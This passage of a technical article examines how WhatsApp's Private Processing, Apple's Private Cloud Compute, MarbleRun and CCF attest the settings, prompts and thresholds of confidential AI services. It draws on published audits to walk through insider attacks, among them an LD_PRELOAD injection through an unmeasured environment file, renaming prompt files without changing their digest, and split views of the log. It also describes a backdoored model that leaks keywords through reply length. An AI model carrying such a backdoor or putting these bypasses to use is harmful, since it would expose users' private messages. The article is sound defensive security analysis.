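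## WhatsApp Private Processing: from unmeasured variables to logged prompts and thresholds

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Meta's Private Processing lets users ask an AI model to summarise those messages or suggest a reply without showing them to Meta. The models run in confidential VMs on AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, and the WhatsApp app checks an attestation report before it sends anything. Six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent most of February 2025 looking for security flaws in the system while Meta was preparing to launch it. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

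When Meta announced the system in April 2025, it promised that any attempt to weaken this protection would either stop the system from working or become publicly discoverable. At the time of the audit, a single settings file could weaken the protection without either happening.

### A settings file outside the measurement

Issue TOB-WAPI-13 in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) concerns a disk image that the host gave each VM at start-up. The VM copied a set of files from this image into its own file system. One of them, `tw_start_main`, contained environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. Meta used them for things like network addresses and port numbers. No measurement covered the file or the disk image.

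Linux gives some variable names a special meaning. If `LD_PRELOAD` contains the path of a library, Linux loads that library into a program before any other. A Meta employee with access to the host could have used this as follows:

1. Put a malicious library on the disk image, in the folder for transparency proofs, and call it `evil.json`. The VM copied every file in that folder whose name ended in `.json`.
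2. Add one line to the variables file: `LD_PRELOAD=/meta/transparency_proofs/evil.json`.
3. Start the VM. Linux would load the library with full administrator rights, and the library could replace the main service with a copy that leaked users' messages.

The boot image would be unchanged, so the processor would sign the usual measurements and the app would accept them. In the invented service, a changed setting loosened a filter, but here it could replace the whole program that users thought they had checked.

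A second security company, NCC Group, reviewed Private Processing in the first half of 2025 and noticed the same file. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) rated the problem as low risk. It discussed what would happen if somebody changed the addresses and port numbers, but did not mention `LD_PRELOAD`. The danger of an unmeasured setting depends on everything that reads it, and even experienced reviewers can misjudge it.

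### Validating a value instead of measuring it

NCC Group recommended that attestation cover the VM's complete configuration. Meta decided against this for the variables because they describe its internal infrastructure and can change quickly. Instead, the VM now checks them before any other start-up program can use them. It accepts only names on a fixed list and values of at most 50 characters, containing only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores. `LD_PRELOAD` is not on the list, and no value can contain a file path because slashes are not allowed.

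Both teams accepted this fix. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives the general rule that developers must either measure the data a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta chose the second option.

Validation limits the harm a value can do, but the host still chooses the value and the verifier can't see it. Validation alone is reasonable for a port number, since a wrong one should at worst break an encrypted connection, but it would not work for the invented service's harm limit. The value `0.80` is three digits and a dot, so it would pass Meta's format check, as would `0.50`. The compiled-in ceiling of 0.60 suggested earlier would reject `0.80`, but the host could still choose any value below the ceiling without the verifier seeing it.

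Measuring the variables would have shown their exact values. But the variables include a task number and an IP address, so a thousand VMs could have needed a thousand different expected measurements, and publishing those values would have revealed part of Meta's network.

Meta did use measurement for another high-severity issue. The host also supplied ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system, and a malicious host could have used false tables to read or change the VM's memory. Meta's new bootloader compares the tables with an expected hash, and the launch measurement covers that hash. This is practical because the tables, unlike the network variables, can be fixed in advance.

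By the end of the fix reviews, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The other eight were of low or informational severity. Two of the partly resolved issues were of high severity, and one of these affects every check inside the VM. Outsiders could not rebuild the VM image from source code, so they had to examine compiled programs to confirm the rules for variables. Hess and colleagues warned that changing a single instruction in one program could add a backdoor.

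### Settings with their own log entries

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper whose third version came out on 20 October 2026, describes how the system now handles its other settings. Meta calls anything security-relevant that the system loads an artifact, and records the digests of artifacts in a log run by Cloudflare. The log has 12 namespaces, which are separate series of entries for different kinds of artifact. Three of them clearly contain settings:

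```
prod.pc.orchestrator.prompt            prompts
prod.pc.orchestrator.integrity_rules   thresholds for integrity checks
prod.pc.orchestrator.trending_topics   list of trending topics
```

The orchestrator is the VM that receives a user's request and passes it to the VMs that run the models. Meta does not define the integrity checks. In the version NCC Group reviewed, a second model checked whether each summary met Meta's standards. If the thresholds belong to that kind of check, they are the closest real counterpart to the invented service's harm limit.

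Container configuration has no namespace of its own. Meta packages each service as a container, together with its configuration and a manifest that lists a hash for each, so a changed configuration for the orchestrator or a model VM should lead to a new entry in the namespace for that container.

Meta builds some settings into the VM image instead, including the rules on which log messages may leave the VM. An engineer who wanted to export more would have to change the code, pass a review and publish a new image. This satisfies Teaclave's rule for runtime settings. Before the VM creates its encryption key, it can export logs without restriction, but at that point it has not received any messages.

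| Setting | How the VM vouches for it | What outside researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log filters | Part of the measured image | The rules, from the released image |
| Container configuration | Hash in the container's manifest | The contents, from the released container |
| System prompts | Logged digest | When a prompt changed, but not its text |
| Integrity thresholds | Logged digest | When they changed; Meta does not specify who can read them |
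| Trending topics | Logged digest | When the list changed; Meta does not specify who can read it |
| Network variables | Format check only | The permitted names and format |

### One prompt's route to the user's phone

Suppose Meta rewrites the prompt that tells the model how to summarise a long conversation. The new text goes through these steps:

1. Meta archives the prompt and sends its digest to Cloudflare.
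2. Cloudflare adds the digest to the log and returns a signed statement. Bakos Lang and colleagues list its contents as a version number, the namespace, the time, the digest and an epoch, a counter that goes up by one with each signature.
3. Before a new VM starts, the host puts the prompt, a manifest and Cloudflare's statement in a shared folder. The package loader, a program in the VM's measured image, hashes the prompt and compares the result with both documents. It loads the prompt only if they match.
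4. A phone connects and sends a random number. The attestation agent, another program in the measured image, creates a new pair of keys. It then assembles an attestation bundle containing the random number, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's statements for the artifacts in use, including the prompt.
5. AMD's security processor signs a report that contains the boot measurements, the hash of the new public key and the hash of the bundle.
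6. The phone checks AMD's signature, the random number and the hashes. It then checks Cloudflare's statements using a key built into the WhatsApp app. Each statement must belong to a trusted namespace, must not have expired and must not be on the revocation list.

If everything passes, the phone encrypts the user's messages so that only this VM can read them, then sends them. The app's policy also specifies which artifacts the bundle must include, so a server can't avoid the check by omitting a required statement.

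The processor never measures the prompt. Software in the VM assembles a bundle for each connection, and the prompt's digest enters the signed report through that bundle rather than through a field the host fills in at launch. The phone therefore relies on the attestation agent to describe the VM correctly. Hess and colleagues reviewed Meta's plan to use containers and warned that a malicious program that escaped its container could produce reports with false container measurements. Such a program could presumably falsify the prompt's digest too.

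Before launch, the two teams found several ways to bypass these checks. The app verified Cloudflare's statement about the VM image if the bundle contained one, but also accepted a bundle without one. Neither the app nor the VMs checked the namespace, so an entry in an unmonitored test log would have passed.

The third failure was inside the VM. Trail of Bits altered an artifact so that it no longer matched its logged digest. The program that checks digests reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway because Meta had configured the checker to run first without requiring it to succeed. Meta fixed all three problems. Tests that use only correct files would not have revealed them, so Trail of Bits recommends also testing with files that the system should reject.

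### File names missing from the digest

Meta had not fixed a weakness in the prompt's digest when Trail of Bits finished its report in August 2025. Meta logs prompts as a folder of files. It hashes each file's contents, joins the hashes in alphabetical order by file name, and hashes the result. The names are not hashed, so somebody can rename the files without changing the digest as long as the contents stay in the same order.

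For example, suppose a folder contains two working prompts and a file called `notes.json` that no program uses:

| Contents | Name when reviewers read it | Name when the VM loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | `notes.json` | `summarize_long_conversations.json` |
| Text B | `summarize_long_conversations.json` | `summarize_short_conversations.json` |
| Text C | `summarize_short_conversations.json` | `unused.json` |

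Both folders have the digest SHA-256(SHA-256(A) ‖ SHA-256(B) ‖ SHA-256(C)). The reviewers may have skipped text A because nothing appeared to use it, yet it is now the live prompt for long conversations. Cloudflare's statement still matches, and the phone accepts it.

Hess and colleagues rated this low severity and recommended packing the folder into one archive, names included, before hashing it. Meta replied that private artifacts cannot contain or run unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. This reply mostly addresses malicious code. A prompt can change what the model does without containing malicious code, so the weakness is more serious for someone who wants to know how the service behaves. The October 2026 white paper does not mention a change to the calculation.

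### Expiry dates and the revocation list

Cloudflare's signature on an old prompt remains valid, so Meta needs other ways to retire the prompt. One is an expiry period, counted from the time in Cloudflare's statement. When NCC Group checked in April 2025, the period was 90 days for every kind of artifact. Meta has since matched it to how often each kind changes. VM images, which Meta releases weekly, expire after a few weeks, while models expire after months. The white paper gives no period for prompts, thresholds or trending topics, so outsiders can't work out how long a server could keep using an old one.

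Meta can withdraw an artifact sooner by adding it to a single revocation list that covers all artifacts. Meta publishes the list every 3 hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each version expires after 24 hours. The VM includes the list in its attestation bundle, and the phone rejects the connection if the list has expired or contains an artifact the VM is using.

Suppose the invented service used this system and revoked its 0.80 threshold at noon. A hostile host with a list signed at 11:59 could keep running the old threshold until 11:59 the next day. If every host did this, then at the rate assumed earlier the service would send about 8,640 of the harmful replies in 24 hours. With honest hosts, the delay would depend mainly on how fast the operator could restart its VMs with the new threshold.

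A shorter validity period would narrow this gap but make the service more fragile. Currently, seven updates in a row can fail before the last good list expires. If each signature lasted four hours, phones would reject the service after a single missed update.

Expiry dates are useless if the host can set the VM's clock back. The VM gets the time from an authenticated time server when it boots, then counts forward with an AMD timer that the host cannot influence. The phone also sends its time with each request, and the service uses the later of the two. NCC Group had suggested using the phone's clock because the phone's owner has no reason to deceive a system that protects their messages.

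### What can change while the VM runs

The revocation list has to change while the VM is running, so the host needs a way to deliver it. According to Meta, the VM has two channels for receiving files. The first carries files that stay the same for the VM's lifetime, such as Cloudflare's statements about the image and other artifacts, and closes before any user's request arrives. The second stays open for files that need updates, such as the revocation list. The VM validates each file before copying it into memory.

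Containers load only once, at boot, so Meta has to restart the VM to run a different version. This rules out an attack in which the host shows the VM a good container during the check and swaps it before use. For normal updates, Meta starts new VMs, sends new traffic to them and then shuts down the old ones.

Meta states this rule only for containers, but a new prompt or threshold probably needs a new VM too, because Cloudflare's statements about other artifacts also arrive through the first channel. The white paper does not specify which channel carries the list of trending topics, which can go out of date within hours. If Meta updated the list in a running VM, a phone that had already connected would have checked the old version.

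A phone accepts any prompt that is logged, current and unrevoked, so Meta could use several at once, either for an A/B test or to create a split view. Targeting one person with a special prompt would be hard, though, because Meta's servers choose a VM without knowing who it is for. An outside company, currently Fastly, relays the phone's request for a VM and hides the phone's IP address, and the login credentials do not identify the user. Targeting a region may be easier. Trail of Bits listed geographic targeting as an unresolved issue, although only of informational severity.

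### A prompt that outsiders can date but not read

Meta divides artifacts into auditable ones, which it releases to eligible researchers, and private ones. All programs are auditable, while models and system prompts are private. The white paper's list of artifact types does not mention thresholds or trending topics, so researchers cannot tell from it whether they may read either.

Digests are useful even without the prompt's text. Anyone can get the log's latest entries and their dates from Cloudflare, so a user whose summaries suddenly got worse could check whether Meta changed the prompt that week. WhatsApp can also produce a report of a user's requests, with digests of the shared artifacts that the VM loaded. Two people who get different results from similar chats could compare their reports, but reporting is off by default, so both would have to turn it on before the problem occurred.

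The digest also prevents Meta from later misrepresenting which prompt it used. If a court or an auditor asked for the prompt in use on a certain day, Meta would have to produce text that matched the logged digest, although the renaming weakness would leave some doubt about which file did what. Grok's prompts on GitHub had the opposite problem, because anyone could read them but nobody outside xAI could match them to a server.

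A digest may reveal the contents of very simple settings. If the file of thresholds held one limit with two decimal places, an outsider who knew the file's format could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which matched. Ten such limits would have about 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 3,500 years.

Someone has to read a prompt to judge whether it is harmless. In 2025, NCC Group read three: one for summarising long conversations, one for short ones, and one for checking the summaries. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that all three suited their tasks and did not seem open to subtle manipulation. Their conclusion covers only the prompts they read. If reviewers published each prompt's digest with their assessment, users could check whether the same prompt had handled their messages.

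NCC Group also suggested depositing private artifacts with a third party, so that it would be possible to prove later what the VM had been running. It called for a precise framework for repeat reviews to help confirm that the prompts and models behave as Meta says.

### What a hidden prompt could leak

Meta argues that it can keep prompts private because they cannot run code. A prompt cannot open a network connection or write to a log, but it can influence the model's output, and some information about that output leaves the VM.

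The first leak is the length of the reply, which encryption does not hide. Hess and colleagues described a model trained to add many invisible characters to its reply whenever a message contains certain keywords. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could then spot the unusually long replies. NCC Group noted that an attacker who had altered the system prompt could also leak information through reply length. Meta considered the risk low and did not add padding to disguise the lengths.

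Web search is a more direct route. When a user asks the AI about something recent, the model can write a search query, which the VM sends unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers. They pass it to a search company without the user's identity. Meta says it designed the model and its prompts to put as little as possible into these queries. Part of the privacy protection therefore depends on prompts that outsiders cannot read.

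Other limits reduce the damage a bad prompt could do. Each query can have up to 100 characters, and the model can send up to five queries per user request, so at most 500 characters per request can leave this way. Users can see the exact queries in the app and can turn web search off. A user who read the queries might notice private details from a chat, which would never appear in the log.

Meta's promise holds fully for a prompt Meta has not logged, because the phone won't connect. If Meta logged a harmful prompt, the public could discover that the prompt had changed, but only people with access to the text could tell it was harmful.

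### Log entries with nothing linking them

Even the dates and digests are only as reliable as Cloudflare, the third party that keeps the log. According to a footnote in the white paper, this is a simple log without a Merkle tree, the tree of hashes used in the transparency logs described earlier.

The phone has to check only one Cloudflare signature for each artifact. Meta can't forge that signature, so neither the company nor any single employee can run an unlogged prompt without Cloudflare's help.

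However, outsiders have no efficient way to confirm that they are all seeing the same history. Hess and colleagues gave an example in which Cloudflare shows one researcher digest A for an epoch and later shows another researcher digest B for the same epoch. Later entries don't depend on that epoch's entry, so the two researchers would have to compare every epoch to find the difference. If they found it, Cloudflare's two signatures would prove that it had changed the record.

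Hess and colleagues proposed including the previous digest in each new one:

`log digest for epoch 101 = SHA-256(log digest for epoch 100, new artifact)`

If two researchers then had the same digest for epoch 101, they would know they agreed on all earlier epochs too. For the longer term, the team recommended an append-only Merkle tree, which would also let a researcher quickly confirm that a newer version of the log had only added entries.

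NCC Group also objected to the terminology. Meta's documents referred to "inclusion proofs", which usually means proofs that an entry is in a Merkle tree, but the phone was only checking a signature. The October 2026 white paper still uses the term in one place.

Meta replied to Trail of Bits that cheating would require two separate companies to work together. NCC Group agreed that this is a real obstacle but noted that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The users' main protection is the damage to those companies' reputations if anyone caught them cheating. Meta also told Trail of Bits in 2025 that future versions would let people verify the log cryptographically without trusting any particular third party. More than a year later, the log still works the old way, so a researcher who wants a history of WhatsApp's prompts that Cloudflare cannot rewrite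 has to save each epoch as it appears.

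## Apple Private Cloud Compute: settings that may change while an attested server runs

When a request to Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers, is too demanding for the device, Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles it. Before a phone sends a request, it checks that the server, which Apple calls a node, runs software listed in a public transparency log. Apple lets some settings change while a node is running. Such a change could alter what the node does after the phone has checked it, unless the attested software limits the values it accepts.

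### Settings at boot, at runtime and in the request

`darwin-init` is the first program to run on a node and has full administrator rights. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of the program by the security company Sentry, reports that `darwin-init` fetches the node's configuration and downloads Apple's operating system and services as signed bundles called cryptexes. It then installs the bundles and restarts the node into normal operation. If a bundle fails to install, the node never finishes booting. This check only compares the installed software with the configuration the node received, so it doesn't catch a bad configuration.

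Other settings can change later. On 7 July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a much longer contents page for Apple's security guide to PCC. The description of a new entry, "Runtime Configuration and Assets", as ConductAtlas reproduces it, refers to properties that Apple can configure at runtime and assets that it distributes from the cloud, both for managing a node's behaviour during a boot session. One appendix covers the node's configuration parameters, and another covers the services that read runtime-updatable configuration.

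Apple therefore doesn't have to restart a node for every change. The one-line descriptions don't specify which settings may change, who may change them, or whether an attestation report covers the new values.

The user's device also makes some choices. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the PCC software on Apple devices. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* reports that a request includes information about the model, the adapter and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The researchers chose a model called `instruct_server_v1.base` for their tests. This name is a label rather than a hash, so it does not by itself establish which weights the node uses.

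The device also decides whether to use PCC. On macOS 15.4, proofreading ran on the computer, while summarising an email went to the cloud. The device decides without telling the user and has no option to use only local models. A software update could make the device send more of a user's text to Apple's servers without any change to those servers or their attestation.

| What affects the result | Who or what chooses it | When it can change | What outsiders can check |
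|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and services | Apple | When a node boots | The release in the transparency log |
| Boot configuration | Whoever supplies it to `darwin-init` | When a node boots | Which approved software the node installed |
| Runtime properties and cloud assets | The contents page does not specify | While a node runs | That the guide has a list of the services that read them |
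| Model and adapter | The user's device | With each request | The names in the request |
| Local model or PCC | The user's device | With the device's software | Which features contact PCC |

### How a runtime setting could break Apple's promises

In *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design, Apple promised that PCC would have no privileged interfaces that let its site reliability staff bypass the privacy protections. Apple also required server metrics and error logs to work without weakening those protections.

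Runtime settings make this promise harder to keep. An engineer who can't log in to a node could still control it by changing its settings. For example, if one setting determined what the node recorded and another where it sent those records, the engineer could change both to read users' requests.

Apple does limit what a node may log. Sentry describes "sealed audit tables" that let only approved fields leave a node. If these tables are part of the attested software, they work like the compiled-in ceiling of 0.60 on the invented service's harm limit. Staff could then record more or fewer of the approved fields, but not add the text of a prompt.

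The attested program could apply similar limits to every runtime setting. For the invented service, they might look like this:

```
block_limit   at most 0.60
log_fields    only from: latency, token_count, error_code
log_address   only from a list compiled into the program
```

If users' data would stay private under even the worst settings the code accepts, it matters much less who can change them. Anyone reading Apple's appendix of runtime settings could check this by looking up the permitted range for each service and working out what the worst combination of values would do.

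Apple also promises non-targetability. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) quotes the requirement that an attacker who has compromised a limited part of PCC must not be able to steer a particular user's requests to the compromised nodes. An outside relay hides the user's IP address, and the system picks nodes at random. Apple uses blind signatures to approve access tokens without being able to recognise them later.

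Suppose an attacker loosens a logging setting on one node out of 1,000. Because nodes are selected at random, the attacker can't choose whose requests go there, but each request has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching it. Among people who send 20 requests a day, about 45 per cent (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) would reach that node at least once in 30 days.

A ruleset sent to every node could do more precise damage by applying a setting only to requests in a certain language from a certain feature. Requests to PCC include both facts. Among a million users, if one in 1,000 wrote in that language and one in 100 of those used that feature, the rule would affect ten people without anyone needing to know their names. To keep the promise, the attested code would have to restrict both the facts a rule may test and the values it may set.

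A setting could also make it easier to link a user's requests to each other. Each device exchanges a long-lived token, which proves it may use PCC, for batches of one-time tokens. Dittmar and colleagues found that anyone who holds both kinds of token and an extra random value can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request. A runtime setting that let nodes export them would remove this protection, although the tokens would still not reveal who the user was.

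Apple's guide also covers "transitive trust", in which one node checks another's attestation on behalf of the user's device. The rule for accepting the other node then matters as much as the device's own check. If staff could change that rule at runtime, a node that had passed the device's check could forward the request to a server that would have failed the same check. Tinfoil avoids this by compiling its list of accepted repositories into its router.

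### CVE-2026-20685: a flaw in the code that loads the configuration

The program that reads the settings can also have security flaws. Drinor Selmanaj found one in `darwin-init` that let an attacker use full administrator rights to write files to a node, and Apple paid him $150,000. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies him as Sentry's founder and chief technology officer. Apple's rewards for PCC start at $50,000, for accidental disclosure of data through a deployment or configuration issue, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

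The flaw was a path traversal. A file's name in an archive can include a path to a different folder. A program that unpacks an archive should reject such names, but `darwin-init` followed them, so a malicious archive could place files elsewhere on the node's disk. Those files were still there when the node began normal operation.

Apple's published source code contained two places where a check might have stopped this attack. The function for validating the configuration of cryptexes was empty, and the configuration could omit the hash for each cryptex. Sentry presents both as controls that could have prevented the attack. A mandatory hash would have helped only against an attacker who could replace a download but not the configuration, because an attacker who controlled both could have supplied a malicious archive with its correct hash.

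Selmanaj used the flaw to make a node send its logs to a server he controlled. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the logs included app names, types of work, request identifiers, timings and token counts, which indicated how long each prompt was. The report does not list the text of prompts or replies among the exposed data, but it says Apple's source code reportedly marks some of that data as unsuitable for public logs. Limiting what a node records is therefore not enough if someone can change where the node sends its logs.

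Neither the replies nor attestation would have revealed this. Attestation appeared to confirm that a node had installed approved software, but it did not measure files on the writable disk that could change how that software behaved. A modified node could therefore look identical to a clean one. WhatsApp had the same kind of problem with an unmeasured file of environment variables.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), dated 18 May 2026, describes a leak of sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged network position. It attributes the fix, in PCC release 5E290.3, to better validation of file paths. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The integrity rating seems too low for a flaw that let an attacker write files as administrator and alter a service's settings.

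Selmanaj tested the flaw only in the Virtual Research Environment, which runs genuine PCC software on a researcher's own computer. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in May. An attacker would also have needed access that ordinary internet users lack, such as control over what a booting node downloads. But Apple's promise of no privileged access is meant to cover insiders and intruders with such access.

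Code that handles configuration needs at least as much scrutiny as code that handles prompts. `darwin-init` processes data from outside with full privileges, before the node's normal services start. A correct attestation report would have confirmed that a node was running exactly the program Apple had published, including the empty function. The record includes better path validation but no change to what attestation measures. If those files remain unmeasured, another bug that allows writes to the same disk could have the same effect.

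Audits of a company's procedures can miss this kind of error. In a public assurance report, Apple (2026) said its controls over the PCC provisioning system were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The official record lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected, so the flaw probably existed for much of that time. Selmanaj found it because Apple lets outsiders run the software, and he could see in the published source that the validating function was empty.

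### What independent researchers could verify in 2026

Dittmar and colleagues could not confirm that Apple's published source code matches the programs it ships, because Apple publishes only part of the source and outsiders can't rebuild the programs and compare the bytes. They therefore changed the access tokens on their own devices and watched how the live service responded.

| Test | Expected from Apple's documents, code or terms | Result |
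|---|---|---|
| Combine a long-lived token from one Mac with one-time tokens from another | Rejected | Accepted |
| Blank out the long-lived token's signature | Rejected | Accepted |
| Blank out the whole long-lived token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Send an expired one-time token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Send a used one-time token again | Rejected | Accepted a few times, then rejected |

The signature test is the most relevant to settings. The published source code checks this signature, but the researchers concluded that the check did not seem to be active. A setting might have turned it off, or Apple might have been running a different version of the code. As with the invented service's harm limit, the source code alone was not enough to tell what the service was doing.

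The inactive check did little harm because it mainly protects Apple against misuse of the service, and a request still needed a valid one-time token. Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

They also confirmed several of Apple's claims. Apple's devices did use the PCC protocol, and replies did not depend on a user's earlier requests. The second result is consistent with the nodes keeping nothing but does not prove it, since a server could store requests without using them in replies.

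The researchers repeated selected requests between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results. They concluded that the model had not changed, even though Apple and Google had announced a new one in January. Anyone with access could use this method to look for a changed model or prompt. It would not detect a change in logging level, or a rule that affected only requests the researchers didn't repeat.

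The accuracy tests were less conclusive. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they gave the model five worked examples first, as Apple had done in 2024, it scored noticeably lower than in Apple's published results. When they asked it to reason step by step instead, its score was between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. They suspected that the mismatch was mainly due to differences in configuration and setup, but they could not rule out a different version of the test or of the model.

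The researchers discovered some limits only by hitting them. A long-lived token could make about 1,000 requests before the service blocked it until the next day. A second limit could disable a token for one or two months, and 400 requests in a row on one day were enough to trigger it. The service that issues one-time tokens and limits how many a device can get is separate from the nodes, so a node's attestation would not reveal a change to these limits.

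### The extension to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, for tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use. Until then it had run only on Apple's own chips. The new nodes use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the requirements remain the same and Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

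The design goes further than an ordinary confidential VM. Apple keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware it uses. For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to fake an attestation report.

Apple also says outsiders must be able to verify the host's software, so researchers should be able to inspect the program that fills in the field Intel provides for a configuration digest at launch. But Apple's announcement doesn't mention this field or explain how the new nodes handle runtime settings.

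Two other measures could limit the damage from a bad setting. The attested keys are in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input, so a faulty setting in the inference software should not expose them directly. The shared inference software also restarts after a short time. A restart clears any changes an attacker has made in memory, but the software could also pick up new settings then.

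Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer. Someone who used the service in June might therefore have had different protections from someone who used it in September, under the same five promises. A dated public record of when Apple turned on each protection would show which ones each person had.

Apple promised to publish all the programs for the new nodes and to update its security guide later in the year. It will also give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode through its bounty programme. A node in research mode must differ from an ordinary node in at least one setting, so researchers will need a complete list of the differences before they can apply their findings to the nodes that serve users.

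## Configuration servers that are themselves attested

An operator who wants to change settings without restarting every confidential VM can move the settings to a separate configuration service and attest that service too. The service runs in a trusted execution environment, proves which code it is running and which settings are in effect, and gives those settings only to servers that pass its attestation check. A user's device can then check one service instead of every machine behind it.

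MarbleRun and the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) are open-source systems that work roughly like this, although neither is specific to AI. Both began with Intel SGX, which protects a single program rather than a whole VM.

### A manifest's route through MarbleRun

MarbleRun, made by Edgeless Systems, calls its configuration service the Coordinator. An administrator gives the Coordinator a manifest, a file that lists the programs allowed to join and the parameters each one gets. Edgeless Systems' *Defining a manifest* allows three kinds of parameter: files, environment variables and command-line arguments. For the invented service, part of the manifest might look like this:

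```
"Packages": {"filter": {"UniqueID": "3fa9..."}},
"Marbles":  {"filter-server": {
    "Package": "filter",
    "Parameters": {"Env": {"BLOCK_LIMIT": "0.50"}}}}
```

The `UniqueID` is the program's measurement, and a "Marble" is a worker that runs the program. Edgeless Systems describes how the limit reaches the worker:

1. The Coordinator starts, creates a root certificate and an intermediate certificate, and gets an attestation report from the processor. The report contains the Coordinator's measurement and the hash of the root certificate.
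2. The administrator checks the report and uploads the manifest.
3. A worker starts, creates its own key and certificate, and gets a report containing the certificate's hash. It uses this certificate to connect to the Coordinator and sends the report.
4. The Coordinator checks that the certificate matches the report and that the worker's measurement is in the manifest.
5. If both checks pass, the Coordinator issues the worker a new certificate, signed with the intermediate one, and sends the parameters. The worker now has a limit of 0.50.

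A user's device does not have to attest the workers. It sends the Coordinator a random number and gets back a report containing this value:

`SHA-256(root certificate ‖ random number)`

According to Edgeless Systems' *Verifying a deployment*, the client compares the Coordinator's measurement with a policy file that comes with each MarbleRun release, then checks that the expected manifest is in effect. After both checks, the client can trust any worker whose certificate leads back to the Coordinator.

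The second check is necessary because the report covers the Coordinator's program and certificate but not the manifest. Two deployments with limits of 0.50 and 0.80 could therefore have the same Coordinator measurement. The Coordinator signs the manifest with its root key, which connects the manifest to the report.

Even the manifest may not contain every value. It can define a secret that an authorised person uploads later, and a secret of type `plain` can contain any data, including a harm limit. The manifest would then have only a placeholder for `BLOCK_LIMIT`, and its hash would stay the same if somebody replaced 0.50 with 0.80. The Coordinator logs these uploads, but Edgeless Systems' *Coordinator client API* lists only the time, the author and the affected item among the logged details, not the new value. A client that needs to know the limit should therefore insist on a manifest that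 contains the value itself.

### Updating a manifest

The manifest also contains the rules for changing it. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest and deployment updates* describes deployments that nobody can change, deployments that accept only newer versions of the listed programs, and deployments in which authorised people can replace the whole manifest. Changing `BLOCK_LIMIT` in the manifest requires the last kind, which is available only in the paid Enterprise edition.

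By default, everyone with permission to replace the manifest must upload an identical copy of the new one before it takes effect. The administrator can set a lower threshold. If the threshold is 1, any one of them can replace the manifest alone, so clients should check the threshold too.

Replacing the manifest does not change workers that are already running. Edgeless Systems' *Updating a manifest* tells administrators to stop and restart workers to enforce an update. If the old manifest had a limit of 0.80, a worker that nobody restarts will keep using that limit.

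The Coordinator creates a new intermediate certificate at each update but keeps the same root certificate. A client can therefore reject workers that started before the update by checking them against the new intermediate certificate. If it checks only against the root, it will accept both old and new workers.

MarbleRun was still active on 22 April 2026, when Edgeless Systems listed an update to its code repository. SGX does not cover GPUs, so in an AI service MarbleRun would suit a filter or router better than the server that runs the model. The company's newer product, Contrast, also has a Coordinator and a manifest. An administrator can force new certificates by uploading the current manifest again, and Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* suggests doing this to limit how long certificates remain valid.

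### Voting on a setting in CCF

CCF, developed at Microsoft, is a database with copies on several machines, each copy inside a TEE. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that separates the people who run the machines from the members who decide what may change. For the invented service, the members might be the AI company, an auditor and two large customers.

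A program called the constitution defines the changes members can propose and the votes each change needs. CCF's default constitution has actions for things like adding users and approving new code, so the operator would have to add one for the harm limit. A change would then go through these steps:

1. A member signs and submits a proposal, such as `{"actions": [{"name": "set_block_limit", "args": {"value": 0.50}}]}`.
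2. The constitution's `validate` function checks the proposal. It could reject any limit above 0.60.
3. Members submit signed ballots, and the `resolve` function counts them. Microsoft's *Governance* gives the example of four equal members, where a strict majority means three votes.
4. The `apply` function writes the new limit to the database, and CCF records the proposal, the votes and the result in its ledger.

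A ballot is a small program that reads the proposal and returns true or false. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* includes a sample ballot that approves a change to a certificate's lifetime if the new value is at most 365 days. But the sample reads only the first action in the proposal, and CCF applies all of a proposal's actions together. A member who adapted it for the harm limit could approve a limit of 0.50 along with a second action that replaced the constitution. Another template on the same page avoids this by requiring exactly one action.

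CCF writes governance records to the ledger without encryption, so anyone with a copy can see who voted for a limit of 0.80.

### What a ledger receipt proves

The ledger is a Merkle tree, like the transparency logs described earlier. Each leaf represents one transaction, and a CCF node regularly signs the hash at the top. A receipt contains one of these signatures and the hashes needed to connect a transaction to the signed hash.

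Howard and colleagues use the seventh transaction in a ledger of ten as an example. In the calculation below, H is the hash function, and `d56` is the combined hash of transactions 5 and 6. The receipt supplies `d8`, `d56`, `d1234` and `d910`, and the checker calculates the rest:

```
d7       = H(hash of changes ‖ hash of commit evidence ‖ hash of claims)
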